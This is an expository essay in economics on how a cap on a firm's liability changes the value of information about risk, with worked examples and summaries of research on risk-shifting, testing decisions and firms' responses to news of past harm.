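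If d is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, an uninformed firm spends 2.3 on every item. The accident risk is then 0.002 for one type and 0.018 for the other, an average of 0.01. An informed firm spends 0.7 on the safer type and 2.9 on the more dangerous one, which brings the risk of each to 0.01. Average spending falls to 1.8 and expected harm stays at 10, so society gains the full saving of about 0.5. If some products have a risk below 0.01 without any care, the firm spends nothing on them once it can recognize them, and expected harm falls.

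This result depends on how care works in the example. Suppose instead that the firm could eliminate the risk by spending 10, and that spending a smaller amount x would reduce it to d × (1 − x/10)², where d is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. An uninformed firm spends 7.5 on each item, and expected harm is 12.5. An informed firm spends 5 on the safer type and 8.3 on the more dangerous one. The safer type now causes more accidents and the more dangerous type fewer, but the increase is larger, so average expected harm rises to 16.7.

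| How care reduces the risk | Average spending on care | Expected harm | Change for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection that works less well on the dangerous type | 3 → 1.5 | 35 → 45 | −8.5 |
| Each unit removes the same share of the remaining risk | 2.3 → 1.8 | 10 → 10 | +0.5 |
| Spending 10 removes the risk completely | 7.5 → 6.7 | 12.5 → 16.7 | −3.3 |

The firm gains from the information in every row of the table. These worked examples, which are not published results, show that when the firm chooses its level of care, a liability cap alone does not determine whether information about danger helps or harms society. The effect also depends on how well care works on safer and more dangerous products.

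### News about harm above the cap

Learning how far harm would exceed the liability cap does not change whether the firm launches, which design it prefers, or how much care it takes. If the cap is 100, an accident that causes harm of 500 costs the firm the same as one that causes 50,000. In the launch model, with a benefit of 10, learning that the harm would be 50,000 rather than 500 would lower society's cut-off for the probability of an accident from 0.02 to 0.0002.

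News about the size of the harm matters to the firm if some possible levels of harm are below its liability cap. If the cap is 100 and the firm learns that an accident would cause harm of 40 instead of 500, its liability falls from 100 to 40. In general, the firm responds to such news only if it changes the average amount the firm would have to pay.

The firm is indifferent to some precautions for the same reason. A containment system that would limit the harm from a spill to 500 instead of 50,000 saves the firm nothing if spills remain as frequent. The firm may even choose a change that makes accidents rarer but much worse. Suppose engineers discover that a redesign would halve the accident risk from 0.02 to 0.01 but increase the harm from 1,000 to 5,000. The firm's expected liability would fall from 2 to 1, while expected harm would rise from 20 to 50. A firm that knows these figures will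 adopt the redesign if it costs less than 1.

A firm does respond to such news if it has ample assets but victims cannot always trace it. It expects to pay the same share of every loss, so an accident that is ten times worse would cost it ten times as much. A firm that would lose customers after a disaster may also care how large the disaster is, even if the courts could take no more from it.

### Models of investors and share prices

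Economists have proved several results about how better information affects welfare in models of companies and their investors, but none of these models includes accident victims. In two of them, better information can reduce welfare, though for reasons other than a cap on what the firm must pay. In the model closest to risk-shifting, better information helps.

*Risk-Taking, Rent-Seeking, and Investment when Financial Markets are Noisy* (Albagli, Hellwig and Tsyvinski, 2014) studies shareholders who decide how much their company invests and then sell shares before the results come in. The buyers include traders with private estimates of the company's prospects and others whose demand is random. The price equals what the shares are worth to the trader who is only just willing to buy. When demand is high, that trader is unusually optimistic, so the price overreacts to good news. It also overreacts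 to bad news. If the company has more to gain in good times than to lose in bad times, the two overreactions do not cancel out, and the shares sell on average for more than their dividends are worth. Shareholders can profit from this by making the company invest too much.

The damage depends partly on how quickly the cost of investment rises as the company expands, which Albagli and colleagues measure with χ. Suppose the market overestimates the return by 20% on average and χ is 0.1, so costs rise slowly. With their cost function, the company would invest about 6.2 times the efficient amount, and its expected loss would be about 6.2 times the expected gain from efficient investment.

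They then add a public signal about the return and assume that the shareholders sell everything. A more precise signal reduces the overpricing, but it also helps the company invest more when prospects are good, which raises the possible gain from efficient investment. If the company's loss is a multiple of that possible gain, the loss may grow even as the multiple falls. For example, if the possible gain doubled while the multiple fell from 6.2 to 5, the loss would rise from 6.2 to 10 times the original gain.

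The exact result applies when returns are lognormal and

1 + χ < e^(1 / (2δ(β + βδ))),

where β is the precision of each trader's private estimate and δ is higher when random demand varies less. The condition holds when expansion is easy and the market is noisy enough. Expected dividends are then negative, and they fall as the public signal improves, as long as the signal and what everyone knew beforehand remain below a certain combined precision. A sufficiently precise signal eventually corrects the prices and raises welfare.

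The company in this result has no debt, and its shareholders profit at the expense of the people who buy their shares. Limited liability enters elsewhere in the paper, where the shareholders can borrow. Debt gives the shares most of the gains and few of the losses, which makes them more overpriced, so the shareholders borrow too much. *Imperfect Financial Markets and Investment Inefficiencies* (2023), by the same three economists, also describes limited liability combined with debt as a source of such one-sided risk. But its abstract and introduction don't mention the result about public information, and the paper containing that result is marked as preliminary.

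Better-informed share prices can also reduce a company's value by weakening its managers' incentives. In *Incentivizing Effort and Informing Investment*, Banerjee, Davis and Gondhi find that when a price reveals more about investment opportunities, it may be less useful for rewarding managers' effort. Cheaper information can therefore make investment more efficient but the firm less valuable.

*Public Information and Inefficient Investment* (Gala and Volpin, 2012) considers entrepreneurs who have no wealth and must borrow from financiers. Halfway through, there is a 50% chance that all projects will need a second investment as large as the first. A public signal gives early news of whether this will happen. Good news encourages entrepreneurs to invest, but each ignores that money invested now will not be available to rescue projects later. The entrepreneurs also receive a private benefit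 that they cannot pledge to lenders, so the price of a loan does not fully reflect the losses that a shortage causes. Without this private benefit, entrepreneurs would not invest too much.

In an example based on their formulas, the financiers start with 100. Each unit invested in a successful project yields 1.5 that lenders can claim and 0.5 that they cannot, at an effort cost of 0.5.

| Accuracy of the public signal | Share of capital invested after good news | Social welfare |
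|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | None | 100 |
| 75% | Half | 106.25 |
| 80% | All | 105 |
| 100% | All | 125 |

At 50% accuracy, entrepreneurs are indifferent between investing nothing and investing any amount up to half of the capital, and welfare is the same in each case. When accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, the entrepreneurs respond by investing the half of the capital that could have rescued their projects, so every project fails if the signal is wrong. This increase in accuracy makes the financiers worse off and the entrepreneurs no better off.

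In Gala and Volpin's model, welfare can be lower with better information than with slightly poorer information, but it is never lower than with no information. The launch model gave a similar result when the eager firm ran a second test on products it had already withdrawn.

Davis and Gondhi examine a firm with risky debt, a case much closer to the example of the steady project and the gamble. Investors decide how much to learn about an investment the firm might make, then trade its shares. The manager, who acts only for the shareholders, can infer some of what the investors know from the share price before deciding whether to invest. In the published version, *Learning in Financial Markets* (2024), Davis and Gondhi conclude that learning from prices makes investment more efficient despite the conflict between shareholders and lenders.

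In the 2019 draft, Davis and Gondhi consider risk-shifting projects, which the manager would undertake if he learned nothing from the price. Information can therefore only stop these projects, and it stops only those that are bad for society. The worst projects also make the shares most sensitive to the firm's prospects, so investors have more reason to learn about them. Davis and Gondhi prove that, for a certain range of initial beliefs, this makes the manager less likely to go ahead with an inefficient project. They suggest this is one reason empirical researchers have found little evidence of risk-shifting.

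Information helps less with debt overhang, where shareholders reject a worthwhile project because too much of the gain would go to lenders. The manager would reject such a project by default, so information can change his decision only by leading him to accept it, which is efficient. But a better project would make the shares less sensitive to the firm's prospects, so investors have less reason to learn about it. Shareholders therefore remain most likely to reject the best projects.

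In both of these cases, the earlier analysis of defaults also finds that society cannot lose. The result can change when a firm would hold back from a risky project, as an example with invented numbers in Davis and Gondhi's setting shows. Suppose a firm owes 30, and its existing business will be worth 100 in a boom or 40 in a slump. A new investment would add 20 in a boom and lose 30 in a slump, so it is worthwhile overall only if the chance of a boom exceeds 0.6. But in a slump the shareholders would lose only 10 and the lenders would bear the other 20, so the shareholders want to invest whenever the chance of a boom exceeds one third.

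If the chance of a boom is 0.5, the firm invests without further information, at an expected loss of 5 to shareholders and lenders together. Suppose the share price moves the manager's estimate to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. He invests only at 0.7, and the average result improves to a gain of 2.5. If the chance is initially 0.3, the firm does not invest without further information. If the price then moves the estimate to 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability, the manager invests at 0.5, at an expected loss of 5. He does so half the time, so the average loss is 2.5. The 2019 draft also considers firms that would hold back from this kind of project, but Davis and Gondhi ask whether one investor's research encourages others to do more, not whether the firm's decisions get worse.

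## Can bad news itself make a firm take more risk?

In the examples so far, a firm learned about a future danger, and when it took more risk, the reason was usually good news. A firm can also learn about harm it has already done, for instance when doctors trace an illness to a product it sold years ago. It can no longer prevent that harm, but the news changes what its owners stand to lose from their next decision. If claims will take everything they have in the firm, they may accept a gamble they would otherwise refuse.

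### Owners with nothing left to lose

Suppose a firm has assets of 30 and believes there is a 10% chance that it will owe 40 for past harm. It can take a gamble that wins 50 with probability 0.3 and otherwise loses 50. If it refuses, the owners keep 30 unless the claim arrives, so they expect 27. If it accepts and wins, its assets grow to 80, and the owners expect to keep 76 after allowing for the claim. If it accepts and loses, they keep nothing. Accepting is therefore worth 0.3 × 76, or 22.8, which is less than 27, so the firm refuses.

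Then the firm learns that it will certainly owe the 40. If it refuses the gamble now, the claimants take everything. If it accepts, the owners have a 30% chance of keeping 40, which is worth 12, so they accept. On average, the gamble loses 20 in total while the owners gain 12, so everyone else loses 32.

| Chance that the firm owes 40 | Owners expect if the firm refuses | Owners expect if the firm accepts | Choice |
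|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 24 | Refuses |
| 10% | 27 | 22.8 | Refuses |
| 33.3% | 20 | 20 | Indifferent |
| 50% | 15 | 18 | Accepts |
| 100% | 0 | 12 | Accepts |

The firm accepts the gamble once the chance of the claim exceeds one third. As in the launch model, the effect of better information depends on what the firm would do without it. A firm that initially puts the chance at 10% would refuse the gamble. If it can learn for certain whether it owes the money, it will gamble in the 10% of cases where it does, and society will lose 2 on average across all cases. A firm that initially puts the chance at 40% would gamble, at an average loss to society of 20. Learning the truth stops it from gambling in the 60% of cases where it owes nothing, which reduces society's average loss to 8.

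A claim can make the firm gamble without bankrupting it. If the firm will certainly owe 10, it keeps 20 by refusing the gamble, while accepting gives it a 0.3 chance of keeping 70, which is worth 21 on average. The owners do better by gambling whenever the certain claim is between about 8.6 and 80. At 80 or more, even a win would leave them with nothing.

This example is part of a wider pattern, which follows from a theorem in the 2025 paper by Curello and colleagues on outside options and risk attitude. They prove that a person with a given attitude to risk becomes less risk-averse when her fallback improves in a particular statistical sense. The firm's owners receive the larger of (assets − claim) and zero, which equals the larger of assets and claim, minus the claim. The choice of gamble doesn't affect the claim being subtracted, so the owners choose as if they had a fallback worth as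 much as the claim. Making a claim of fixed size more likely improves this fallback in the required sense. A firm that cares only about its average payoff therefore never turns against a gamble because the claim has become more likely, and it may accept gambles it used to refuse. This application to claims is a short derivation from the theorem.

The theorem assumes that the fallback and the gamble are independent. This assumption is plausible if the firm speculates on oil prices while it waits for a verdict on an old drug. It fails if the gamble is to double production of the same drug, because proof that the drug injured people would also reduce future sales.

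### Owners who dislike risk

Risk-averse owners are less willing to gamble, but limited liability still leads them to take more risk. In *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, Gollier, Koehl and Rochet (1997) show that a risk-averse firm always invests more in a risky project with limited liability than it would if it had to cover all its losses. If the firm's value is below a certain positive level, it invests as much as it can, which they call betting for resurrection. Both results arise because limited liability caps the owners' losses. Risk-averse owners give extra weight to large losses, but they ignore any part of a loss that others would bear.

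Suppose the owners in the earlier example are risk-averse and value wealth at its square root, so they care as much about going from 0 to 4 as about going from 4 to 16. If the firm is sure to owe 20, they can keep 10 or take a 30% chance of keeping 60. They keep the 10, although owners who looked only at averages would gamble. If the firm is sure to owe 40, both kinds of owner gamble, because the safe choice would leave them nothing. The amount the firm is sure to owe must exceed about 25 before the risk-averse owners gamble, compared with 8.6 for owners who look only at averages.

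Bad news that leaves the firm well above the critical level may not make it take more risk. An earlier version of the paper, *Risk-Taking Behaviour With Expected Utility and Limited Liability*, notes that adding to a firm's equity does not always make it take less risk. By the same reasoning, losing equity does not always make it take more.

Uncertainty about a claim may weaken risk aversion even if the claim never arrives. In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) study people whose wealth is already uncertain for reasons unrelated to the gamble they are offered. They prove that someone with limited liability should accept any gamble with a positive average return if its stakes are small enough. The proof assumes little more than that the person prefers more money to less. The result covers only favorable gambles, so it gives no reason to accept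 the one in the example.

### A bank model with the opposite result

Barik and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Can Limited Liability Increase Stability for Banks*, conclude that limited liability makes a bank hold fewer risky assets. Their bank divides wealth of 1 between a safe account and a risky bond. Without limited liability, it maximizes its average final wealth, X, and puts as much into the bond as a separate limit on expected losses allows. With limited liability, its payoff is the larger of X and a bankruptcy level, set at 0.75 in their numerical example.

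The model cannot be solved in a convenient form with that payoff, so the paper replaces the payoff with a power of X. The best-fitting exponent for wealth between 0 and 1.2 is 0.1821. For part of the year, a bank that maximizes the average of X^0.1821 holds less of the risky bond than one that maximizes the average of X.

The replacement reverses the bank's attitude to risk. Take a bet that raises wealth from 1 to 1.2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise lowers it to 0.7, which leaves average wealth unchanged. Under the original payoff, the bet is worth 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 1.02, and not betting is worth 1, so the bank takes the bet. Under the replacement, the bet is worth only about 0.995, so the bank refuses it. The original payoff is flat below 0.75 because the owners cannot lose any more, whereas the replacement falls more and more steeply as wealth approaches zero. The lower holdings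 of risky bonds come from this approximation, so they are not evidence that limited liability makes a bank more careful.

### Future profits and managers' jobs

A firm that expects future profits would lose them, as well as its present assets, if it went bankrupt. Suppose the firm in the example would earn future profits worth 8, but only if it avoids bankruptcy. If it is certain to owe 15, refusing the gamble is worth 15 + 8 = 23, and accepting is worth 0.3 × (65 + 8) = 21.9, so it refuses. Without the future profits it would accept, because accepting would be worth 19.5 and refusing only 15.

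If it owes 40, it will lose the future profits unless it gambles and wins. Accepting the gamble is then worth 14.4 instead of 12. Future profits therefore make a firm less willing to gamble if it can survive by playing safe, but more willing if it can't.

Berg and Heider (2024), in *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, find a similar pattern without assuming any future profits. In their model, a firm avoids risk to keep its access to cheap loans. In their simplest example, an owner's firm is worth 100 and owes 70. In each of two periods, she can leave the firm's value unchanged or bet on a coin flip that adds or subtracts 20. Bankruptcy costs 10.

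If she takes the first flip and loses, the firm is worth 80 and must borrow 70 again. Lenders know that she will then want to flip again, so they demand a repayment of 90, which leaves her share worth only 5 on average. If she wins the first flip, her share is worth 50. The first flip is therefore worth 27.5 to her, less than the 30 she has if she plays safe. But an owner who learned that her firm was worth 80 in the last period would gamble.

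In this model, lenders restrain the firm by setting new terms when they see its condition. This requires that the debt be short-term and that the owner cannot simply sell the firm's assets and repay. Accident victims cannot restrain a firm this way, although a bank that lends to it may.

A chief executive has more reason for caution than a shareholder with stakes in many companies, because she may lose her job and much of her savings if her firm fails. In *Playing it Safe?*, Gormley and Matsa (2014) found that firms took less risk after laws against hostile takeovers gave managers more protection from outside pressure. These firms held more cash and made over a quarter more acquisitions outside their main business than unaffected firms in the same state and industry. Investors reacted badly to these acquisitions, which were concentrated among firms with a greater risk of distress. The managers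 seem to have used their greater freedom to reduce risk at the shareholders' expense. A manager whose firm is certain to fail has less reason for such caution, since she will lose her job anyway.

### Firms that learned of a carcinogen

In theory, then, bad news can make a firm take more risk or less. To test directly whether better information leads firms with limited liability to do more harm, researchers would need to compare firms that received more and less precise information and whose liability caps differed for unrelated reasons. They would also need to measure the harm to outsiders. Each of the main studies of firms in trouble meets only some of these requirements.

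The study closest to the example is *Growing Out of Trouble?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2011), which examines firms whose workers had been handling a chemical when the US government listed it as a known or likely carcinogen. Such a listing is news of past harm. Employers must compensate workers for illnesses caused by the job even if nobody knew of the danger at the time, but the illnesses and the bills may take years to appear. Asbestos, the worst precedent, led to claims against more than 8,400 companies and bankrupted at least 85 of them.

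Gormley and Matsa studied 121 chemicals that the government listed from 1983 onwards. They identified the industries that used these chemicals from a survey in which inspectors visited 4,490 workplaces between 1981 and 1983. A firm counted as exposed if at least 7.5% of the workers in its industry had contact with a newly listed chemical. They compared the 2,209 exposed firms with 8,373 others in similar industries over the ten years before and after each listing.

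After a listing, exposed firms grew about 10% larger than the others. Among the quarter of firms that had been most at risk of bankruptcy, assets rose by 38% and sales by 48% relative to similar firms without exposure, while the firms least at risk did not grow.

At least 47% of this growth came from acquisitions, many of them in unrelated industries. The acquired firms were larger than other takeover targets and produced more cash, and the buyers relied more on shares to pay for them. All this made the buyers less likely to fail, so the growth was not a bet for resurrection. The acquisitions also in effect raised the buyers' liability caps, because the acquired businesses became liable for the old harm too, which gave future claimants more to collect.

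Shareholders may have preferred another response. Exposed buyers paid takeover premiums nearly 14 percentage points higher than unexposed buyers did, and their share prices performed worse when they announced the deals. Exposed firms grew most where managers held large stakes in the firm or shareholders had little power to replace them. Those with strong shareholder rights paid out more money to their shareholders instead of growing. Gormley and Matsa point out that such payouts can benefit shareholders by moving capital out of the reach of damage claims, which lowers the cap on their losses.

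These results show how firms respond to bad news about an old danger, and they are strong evidence against the idea that such news usually leads to reckless bets. But because every listing was bad news, the study cannot show how firms respond to more precise information, some of which would be reassuring. A listing also changed firms' legal position, because they had to warn their employees and risked lawsuits for willful misconduct if they then took few precautions. The comparison by bankruptcy risk comes closest to comparing firms with different caps, but weak firms differ from strong ones in many other ways. Gormley and Matsa measured the firms' growth and finances, but not how many workers later fell ill.

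Most of the exposed firms also had time before they had to pay, and value left to protect. The firm in the example has neither, since it must pay at once and can't afford to. Large companies can often delay payment. *Coping with Insidious Injuries* (Calhoun and Hiller, 1988), a study of the asbestos maker Johns-Manville, finds that powerful firms can postpone and sometimes escape liability for slow-developing diseases, but that they may also be able to compensate victims.

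### Oil companies near bankruptcy

In *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, Gilje (2016) studied firms much closer to failure. He used the annual reports of 184 US oil and gas companies, which must report spending on exploration separately from spending on developing known fields. Exploration is riskier. About 26% of the exploratory wells in his sample were unsuccessful, compared with 4% of the development wells. A successful well can also rescue a struggling company within months, so these firms had an unusually good opportunity to gamble.

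The firms took less risk instead. In years when a firm's debt was in the top quarter of the sample, the share of its spending that went to high-risk projects was 21.6% lower relative to the average. According to a 2015 draft of the paper, the share was 23.8% lower in the year before a bankruptcy, though the sample contained only 16 bankruptcies.

Firms that plan to drill fewer risky wells may also choose to borrow more, which could produce the same pattern. Gilje therefore examined two sudden falls in energy prices, in 1998 and 2008. In January 2008, for example, futures contracts implied a December oil price of about $94 a barrel, but the actual price was about $41. He compared firms that had similar debts beforehand but different mixes of oil and gas, so that the price falls hurt some more than others. In the 2015 draft, the estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% for the hard-hit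 firms and from 4% to 18% for the rest. Relative to the others, the hard-hit firms cut the high-risk share of their spending by about three-quarters of the average share.

The cuts were concentrated among firms with short-term debt, bank loans and strict loan conditions. None of the loan contracts limited exploration directly, but many required the firm to meet financial targets, which gave the bank a chance to intervene. This fits the theory that lenders can restrain a borrower whose loan is soon due for renewal. The result is therefore a poor guide to how a firm would behave if it had few bank loans and owed most of its money to accident victims.

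Gilje's experiment tests how a sudden loss of wealth affects firms' choice between risky and safe investments. The price falls made firms poorer without giving some of them more precise information than others. The risk he measures is mainly financial, since an unsuccessful well loses the company's investors money but does not necessarily harm anyone else.

*Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2020), a later study of 69 oil and gas firms, found that debt can distort investment in another way. Heavily indebted firms complete projects too early, which reduces their long-run value. They do this especially before renegotiating their debts, apparently to have more collateral to show their lenders.

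Other evidence on risk-shifting is mixed. Berg and Heider surveyed the research on ordinary companies and found that a third of the papers link more debt to more risk-taking, a third link it to less, and the rest find a U-shape. Their own data for 2010 to 2019, covering listed US firms and listed and private European firms, also show a U-shape. Returns at firms with medium debt varied only about half as much as returns at firms with low or high debt. This matches their model, in which firms with medium debt avoid risk, the most indebted firms gamble, and firms with little debt are indifferent to risk. But this correlation could have other causes. For example, a firm with a volatile business may end up deep in debt because of its losses.

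### Small firms and slow-acting hazards

A firm that learns of a hazard can also move it into a company with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause illness long after exposure. The damages may be enormous, so a firm has a strong reason to avoid paying them, and the delay gives it time to arrange this. It can stop doing the hazardous step itself and buy the work from a small separate company, which may have few assets to pay damages when the workers fall ill.

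Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in US liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how often small corporations entered hazardous industries. They conclude that divestiture to avoid liability may be a significant problem. Their evidence concerns how firms arrange their liability when the law changes, so it does not isolate the effect of learning more about a hazard. Small companies may also enter an industry for other reasons, and a count of new companies does not show whether workers were in more danger. Akey and Appel's work on companies' protection from their subsidiaries' debts comes closer to studying changes in the liability cap itself.

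Selling a hazardous business does much less to protect a firm from liability for harm it has already done. Gormley and Matsa explain that a company that sells a hazardous plant remains liable for its workers' earlier exposure, and that courts can hold a parent company responsible for a subsidiary it set up to avoid foreseeable damages. This may be one reason the firms in their study bought safer businesses instead of only trying to get rid of dangerous ones. But a firm that learns of a hazard before anyone has been exposed can leave the work to a small company from the start, and that company will have little to lose even before any bad news arrives.

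## Do firms with capped liability want to know the risks?

So far the firm has received information without asking for it. In practice it usually has to pay for a test, and it does so only if it expects the result to be worth more than the test costs. A cap on liability can lower or raise the value of a test to the firm.

The hesitant firm from the launch model is an example. A launch is worth 10 to the firm and to society, an accident causes harm of 1,000, and a test will put the risk of an accident at either 0.05 or 0.19. The table gives the value of the test under different liability caps.

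| Liability cap | Choice without the test | Most the firm would pay for the test | Society's gain from the test, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the full harm) | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | Holds back | 1.25 | −20 |
| 100 | Holds back | 2.5 | −20 |
| 70 | Launches | 1.65 | +90 |
| 50 | Launches | 0 | 0 |

A firm that would pay for all the harm has no use for this test, because the risk is too high to launch even after the better result. As the cap falls, the firm becomes willing to pay for a test that makes society worse off. At a cap of 70, the test would stop a very harmful launch half the time, but the firm would pay less for it than at a cap of 100. At a cap of 50, the firm would launch after either result, so it wouldn't test.

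### Liability, insurance and learning

In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (1992), Shavell asked whether the law gives people enough reason to learn about the dangers they create. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), he found that under strict liability, injurers who care only about average outcomes acquire the right amount of information and then take the right amount of care. Because they bear the whole cost of accidents, information about risk is worth as much to them as to society.

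Under a negligence rule, firms may have too much reason to learn about the risks. Kaplow and Shavell argued in the same year that an injurer that finds out what proper care requires, and then takes it, escapes liability for the accidents that still happen. Part of the injurer's gain from learning therefore comes at the victims' expense.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle add risk-averse injurers and liability insurance, and find that these injurers may prefer not to learn their risk even when the information is free. Suppose a business owner has wealth of 100 and her utility is the square root of her wealth. An accident is equally likely to be one that does little damage or one that does a lot, and she doesn't know which. If she finds out, care and full insurance will cost her 19 in the first case and 64 in the second, an average of 41.5. If she doesn't, she will choose a level of care that suits neither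 case, and care and insurance will cost her 43. Finding out would save her 1.5 on average, but it would replace a certain cost with a gamble between 19 and 64. She would pay 2.25 to avoid that gamble, which is more than the 1.5 she would save, so she prefers not to find out.

Under strict liability, society has no reason to object to her choice, since victims receive full compensation either way. The loss comes from risk that people could have shared, as in Hirshleifer's burning-houses example. The loss also depends on how the insurer writes the policy. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe a contract that charges everyone the same premium and gives a rebate to those who learn that they are dangerous and take extra care. That contract removes the gamble and makes information valuable again. Without insurance, a risk-averse injurer under strict liability always gains from learning.

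This work does not cover firms with capped liability, because it assumes that the injurer can pay for the largest possible loss. A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy full insurance, so it is unlikely to stay ignorant to get a steady premium.

### How much evidence is enough?

Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, put the cap and the decision to test into one model. A firm has a product that is either safe or certain to cause harm, and it starts with a private estimate of the danger. It can then watch a running score,

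X = t + noise if the product is dangerous, X = −t + noise if it is safe,

where t is the time spent testing. The noise is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, multiplied by σ. A falling score is therefore reassuring, but the firm needs time to tell a real trend from chance. Each unit of time costs it c.

At every moment the firm can launch the product, abandon it or keep testing. Its best plan is to choose two score levels and launch if the score falls to the lower one or abandon the product if it rises to the upper one. A regulator can act only if harm follows a launch, in which case it sees the final score and can impose a penalty up to the cap.

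Poggi and Strulovici assume that the ratio of the firm's maximum loss to its profit is less than the ratio of the harm to the social benefit (A/b < H/B). The firm's cut-off is above society's exactly when this holds. Under this assumption, the product can be worth more to society than to the firm.

They prove that even if the regulator always imposes the largest possible penalty, the firm launches on weaker evidence of safety than society would want. Society's payoff from launching at a given risk estimate equals

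(H/A) × (the firm's payoff − k), where k = b − BA/H.

Under the assumption, k is positive, so society favors a launch less than the firm does at any level of evidence. H/A is greater than 1, so society also has more at stake for each unit spent on testing, which makes it worth testing for longer. Both differences lower the risk at which society would launch.

The launch model shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the cap is 100, a day of testing costs 0.1, and σ is 10. Solving the model for the firm and for society gives the following plans.

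| Starting risk | What the firm does | What society would want |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Launches at once | Test, then launch at 0.4% or abandon at 3.1% |
| 12% | Tests, then launches at 4.8% or abandons at 23% | Abandon at once |
| 30% | Abandons at once | Abandon at once |

At a starting risk of 2%, the firm skips testing that society would want. At 12%, it tests for 18 days on average, although society would prefer it to abandon the product immediately. Poggi and Strulovici describe the firm's due diligence as too low, but their proof concerns the evidence on which the firm launches, not how long it tests. A firm with capped liability can test a dangerous product for longer than society would want because it is looking for a result that would make launching worthwhile for the firm, though not for society.

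### Why firms with worse expectations test more

A firm that expects more danger demands stronger evidence before it launches. When the penalty is fixed, every firm in the example that tests at all will launch once its risk estimate falls to 4.8%. A firm that starts at 6% needs evidence that is only 1.25 times as likely for a safe product as for a dangerous one, while a firm that starts at 20% needs evidence that is nearly five times as likely.

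Poggi and Strulovici prove that the ranking also holds when the penalty varies with the evidence. A firm that knew its product was safe would launch at once, since further testing would cost money without changing its decision. A firm can therefore gain from testing only if its product is dangerous, so a firm that thinks danger more likely has more to gain. This argument depends on the regulator penalizing only products that cause harm. If the regulator could also charge a fee at launch for harmless products, firms with safer products might gather more evidence than firms with riskier ones.

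The ranking applies to firms that still hope to launch. In the example, a firm that starts above 23% gives up without testing.

### A discount for good evidence

Although the regulator cannot raise the penalty above the cap, it can encourage more testing by lowering the penalty for a firm that had strong evidence of safety when it launched. Poggi and Strulovici show that such a schedule can make firms wait for any stronger level of evidence the regulator chooses, provided that it requires stronger evidence from firms with worse expectations. The regulator charges the full cap after a launch on weak evidence and, at the target level, cuts the penalty just enough to make the extra testing worthwhile for the firm. It can announce one schedule for all firms without first asking what they believe.

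Suppose the firm in the example starts at a risk of 12% and would launch at 4.8% under a flat penalty of 100. To make it wait until the risk is 3%, the regulator has to cut the penalty at that level of risk to about 82. To make it wait until the risk is 2%, the regulator has to cut the penalty there to about 20. Society's expected loss, including the cost of testing, then falls from 25 to 9.

Waiving the penalty entirely would lower the risk at launch only to about 1.9%. To lower it to society's cut-off of 1%, the regulator would have to pay the firm more than 300 after an accident. The model allows such negative penalties as a reward for unusually careful testing, but a court would be very unlikely to order one. These calculations are not in the paper. If testing cost less, smaller discounts would have a larger effect.

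The discount also depends on the regulator seeing the true final score. If a firm could run several tests and report only the best result, it would get the discount without the evidence meant to justify it.

### Firms that stop watching the market

*Rational overoptimism and limited liability* (Gemmi, 2024), a paper on credit booms, argues that protection from losses makes firms and banks stop paying attention, and that this ignorance leads them to take too much risk. This is the strongest case against the idea that better information makes firms with limited liability more dangerous.

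In his model, many firms borrow from local banks to invest, and they all sell to the same buyer. A firm's productivity depends partly on its own circumstances and partly on general conditions. Each firm and its bank get a free but noisy signal of the firm's productivity, and for a fee they can also learn about general conditions. When productivity rises everywhere, all the firms produce more and prices fall. A firm that has paid the fee expects this and borrows less. A firm that has not paid mistakes some of the general improvement for its own good luck, so it expects a higher price than it will get and borrows too much.

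The banks make the same mistake, so they charge too little for loans that are about to become riskier. After a boom, defaults rise and the banks lose money. This fits studies showing that rapid credit growth and low risk premiums tend to precede crises, and that bank shares do badly after credit booms.

Gemmi measures limited liability as the share of losses that firms and banks escape. He sets the fee for information at about 3% of a firm's dividends, low enough that everyone pays it if they bear their losses in full. As they escape a larger share, fewer pay. If he forces them all to stay informed, limited liability still leads to more borrowing and more defaults on average, but defaults no longer rise in booms.

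Firms protected from losses have less reason to learn about risks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a firm can expand its factory. It will gain 40 if its rivals do not expand and lose 30 if they do, with equal odds. Without more information, it expands. A report on its rivals' plans would let it avoid a loss of 30 half the time, so the report is worth 15. If someone else would cover 80% of the loss, the report is worth only 3. If the report costs 5, a firm that bears its own losses buys it and expands half the time, while the protected firm does not buy it and always expands.

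The firm in this example would take the risk by default, like the firm with a cap of 70 in the first table, so information can only hold it back. Gemmi's result therefore agrees with the launch model about how information affects a firm that would otherwise go ahead, and adds a reason why such a firm may not want the information. The result does not cover a firm that would otherwise stay out. Even in his model, information reduces borrowing only in booms. In a slump, inattentive firms are too pessimistic, so knowing more would lead them to borrow more.

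The result also depends on prices falling when rivals expand. If a rival's expansion instead raised demand for a firm's product, news of a general boom would encourage the firm to borrow. Many models of financial crises work this way, with investors knowingly taking on more debt because others are doing so. Gemmi argues that falling prices are the more plausible assumption for the industries he studies. Even then, ignorance of general conditions would dampen the boom rather than amplify it unless firms would learn more from those conditions about the coming fall in prices than about their own higher productivity.

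In the model, a firm that cannot repay its loan bears a bankruptcy cost proportional to its capital. Gemmi notes that limited liability is linked to attention only when firms face this cost, but inattention is linked to overoptimism even without it.

Protecting the banks reduces firms' attention much more than protecting the firms does. An uninformed firm is a riskier borrower, so a bank with its own money at stake charges it a higher rate, which gives the firm a reason to stay informed. Accident victims can't raise a firm's loan rate, so a firm that endangers strangers would face this pressure only from lenders who expect an accident to cost them money too.

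Gemmi solves the model numerically with standard parameter values rather than estimating it from data. As more direct evidence on incentives, he cites an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2014), which showed that the way a bank pays its loan officers, including whether they share in losses, affects how much effort they put into assessing borrowers.

### Ignorance of the worst outcomes

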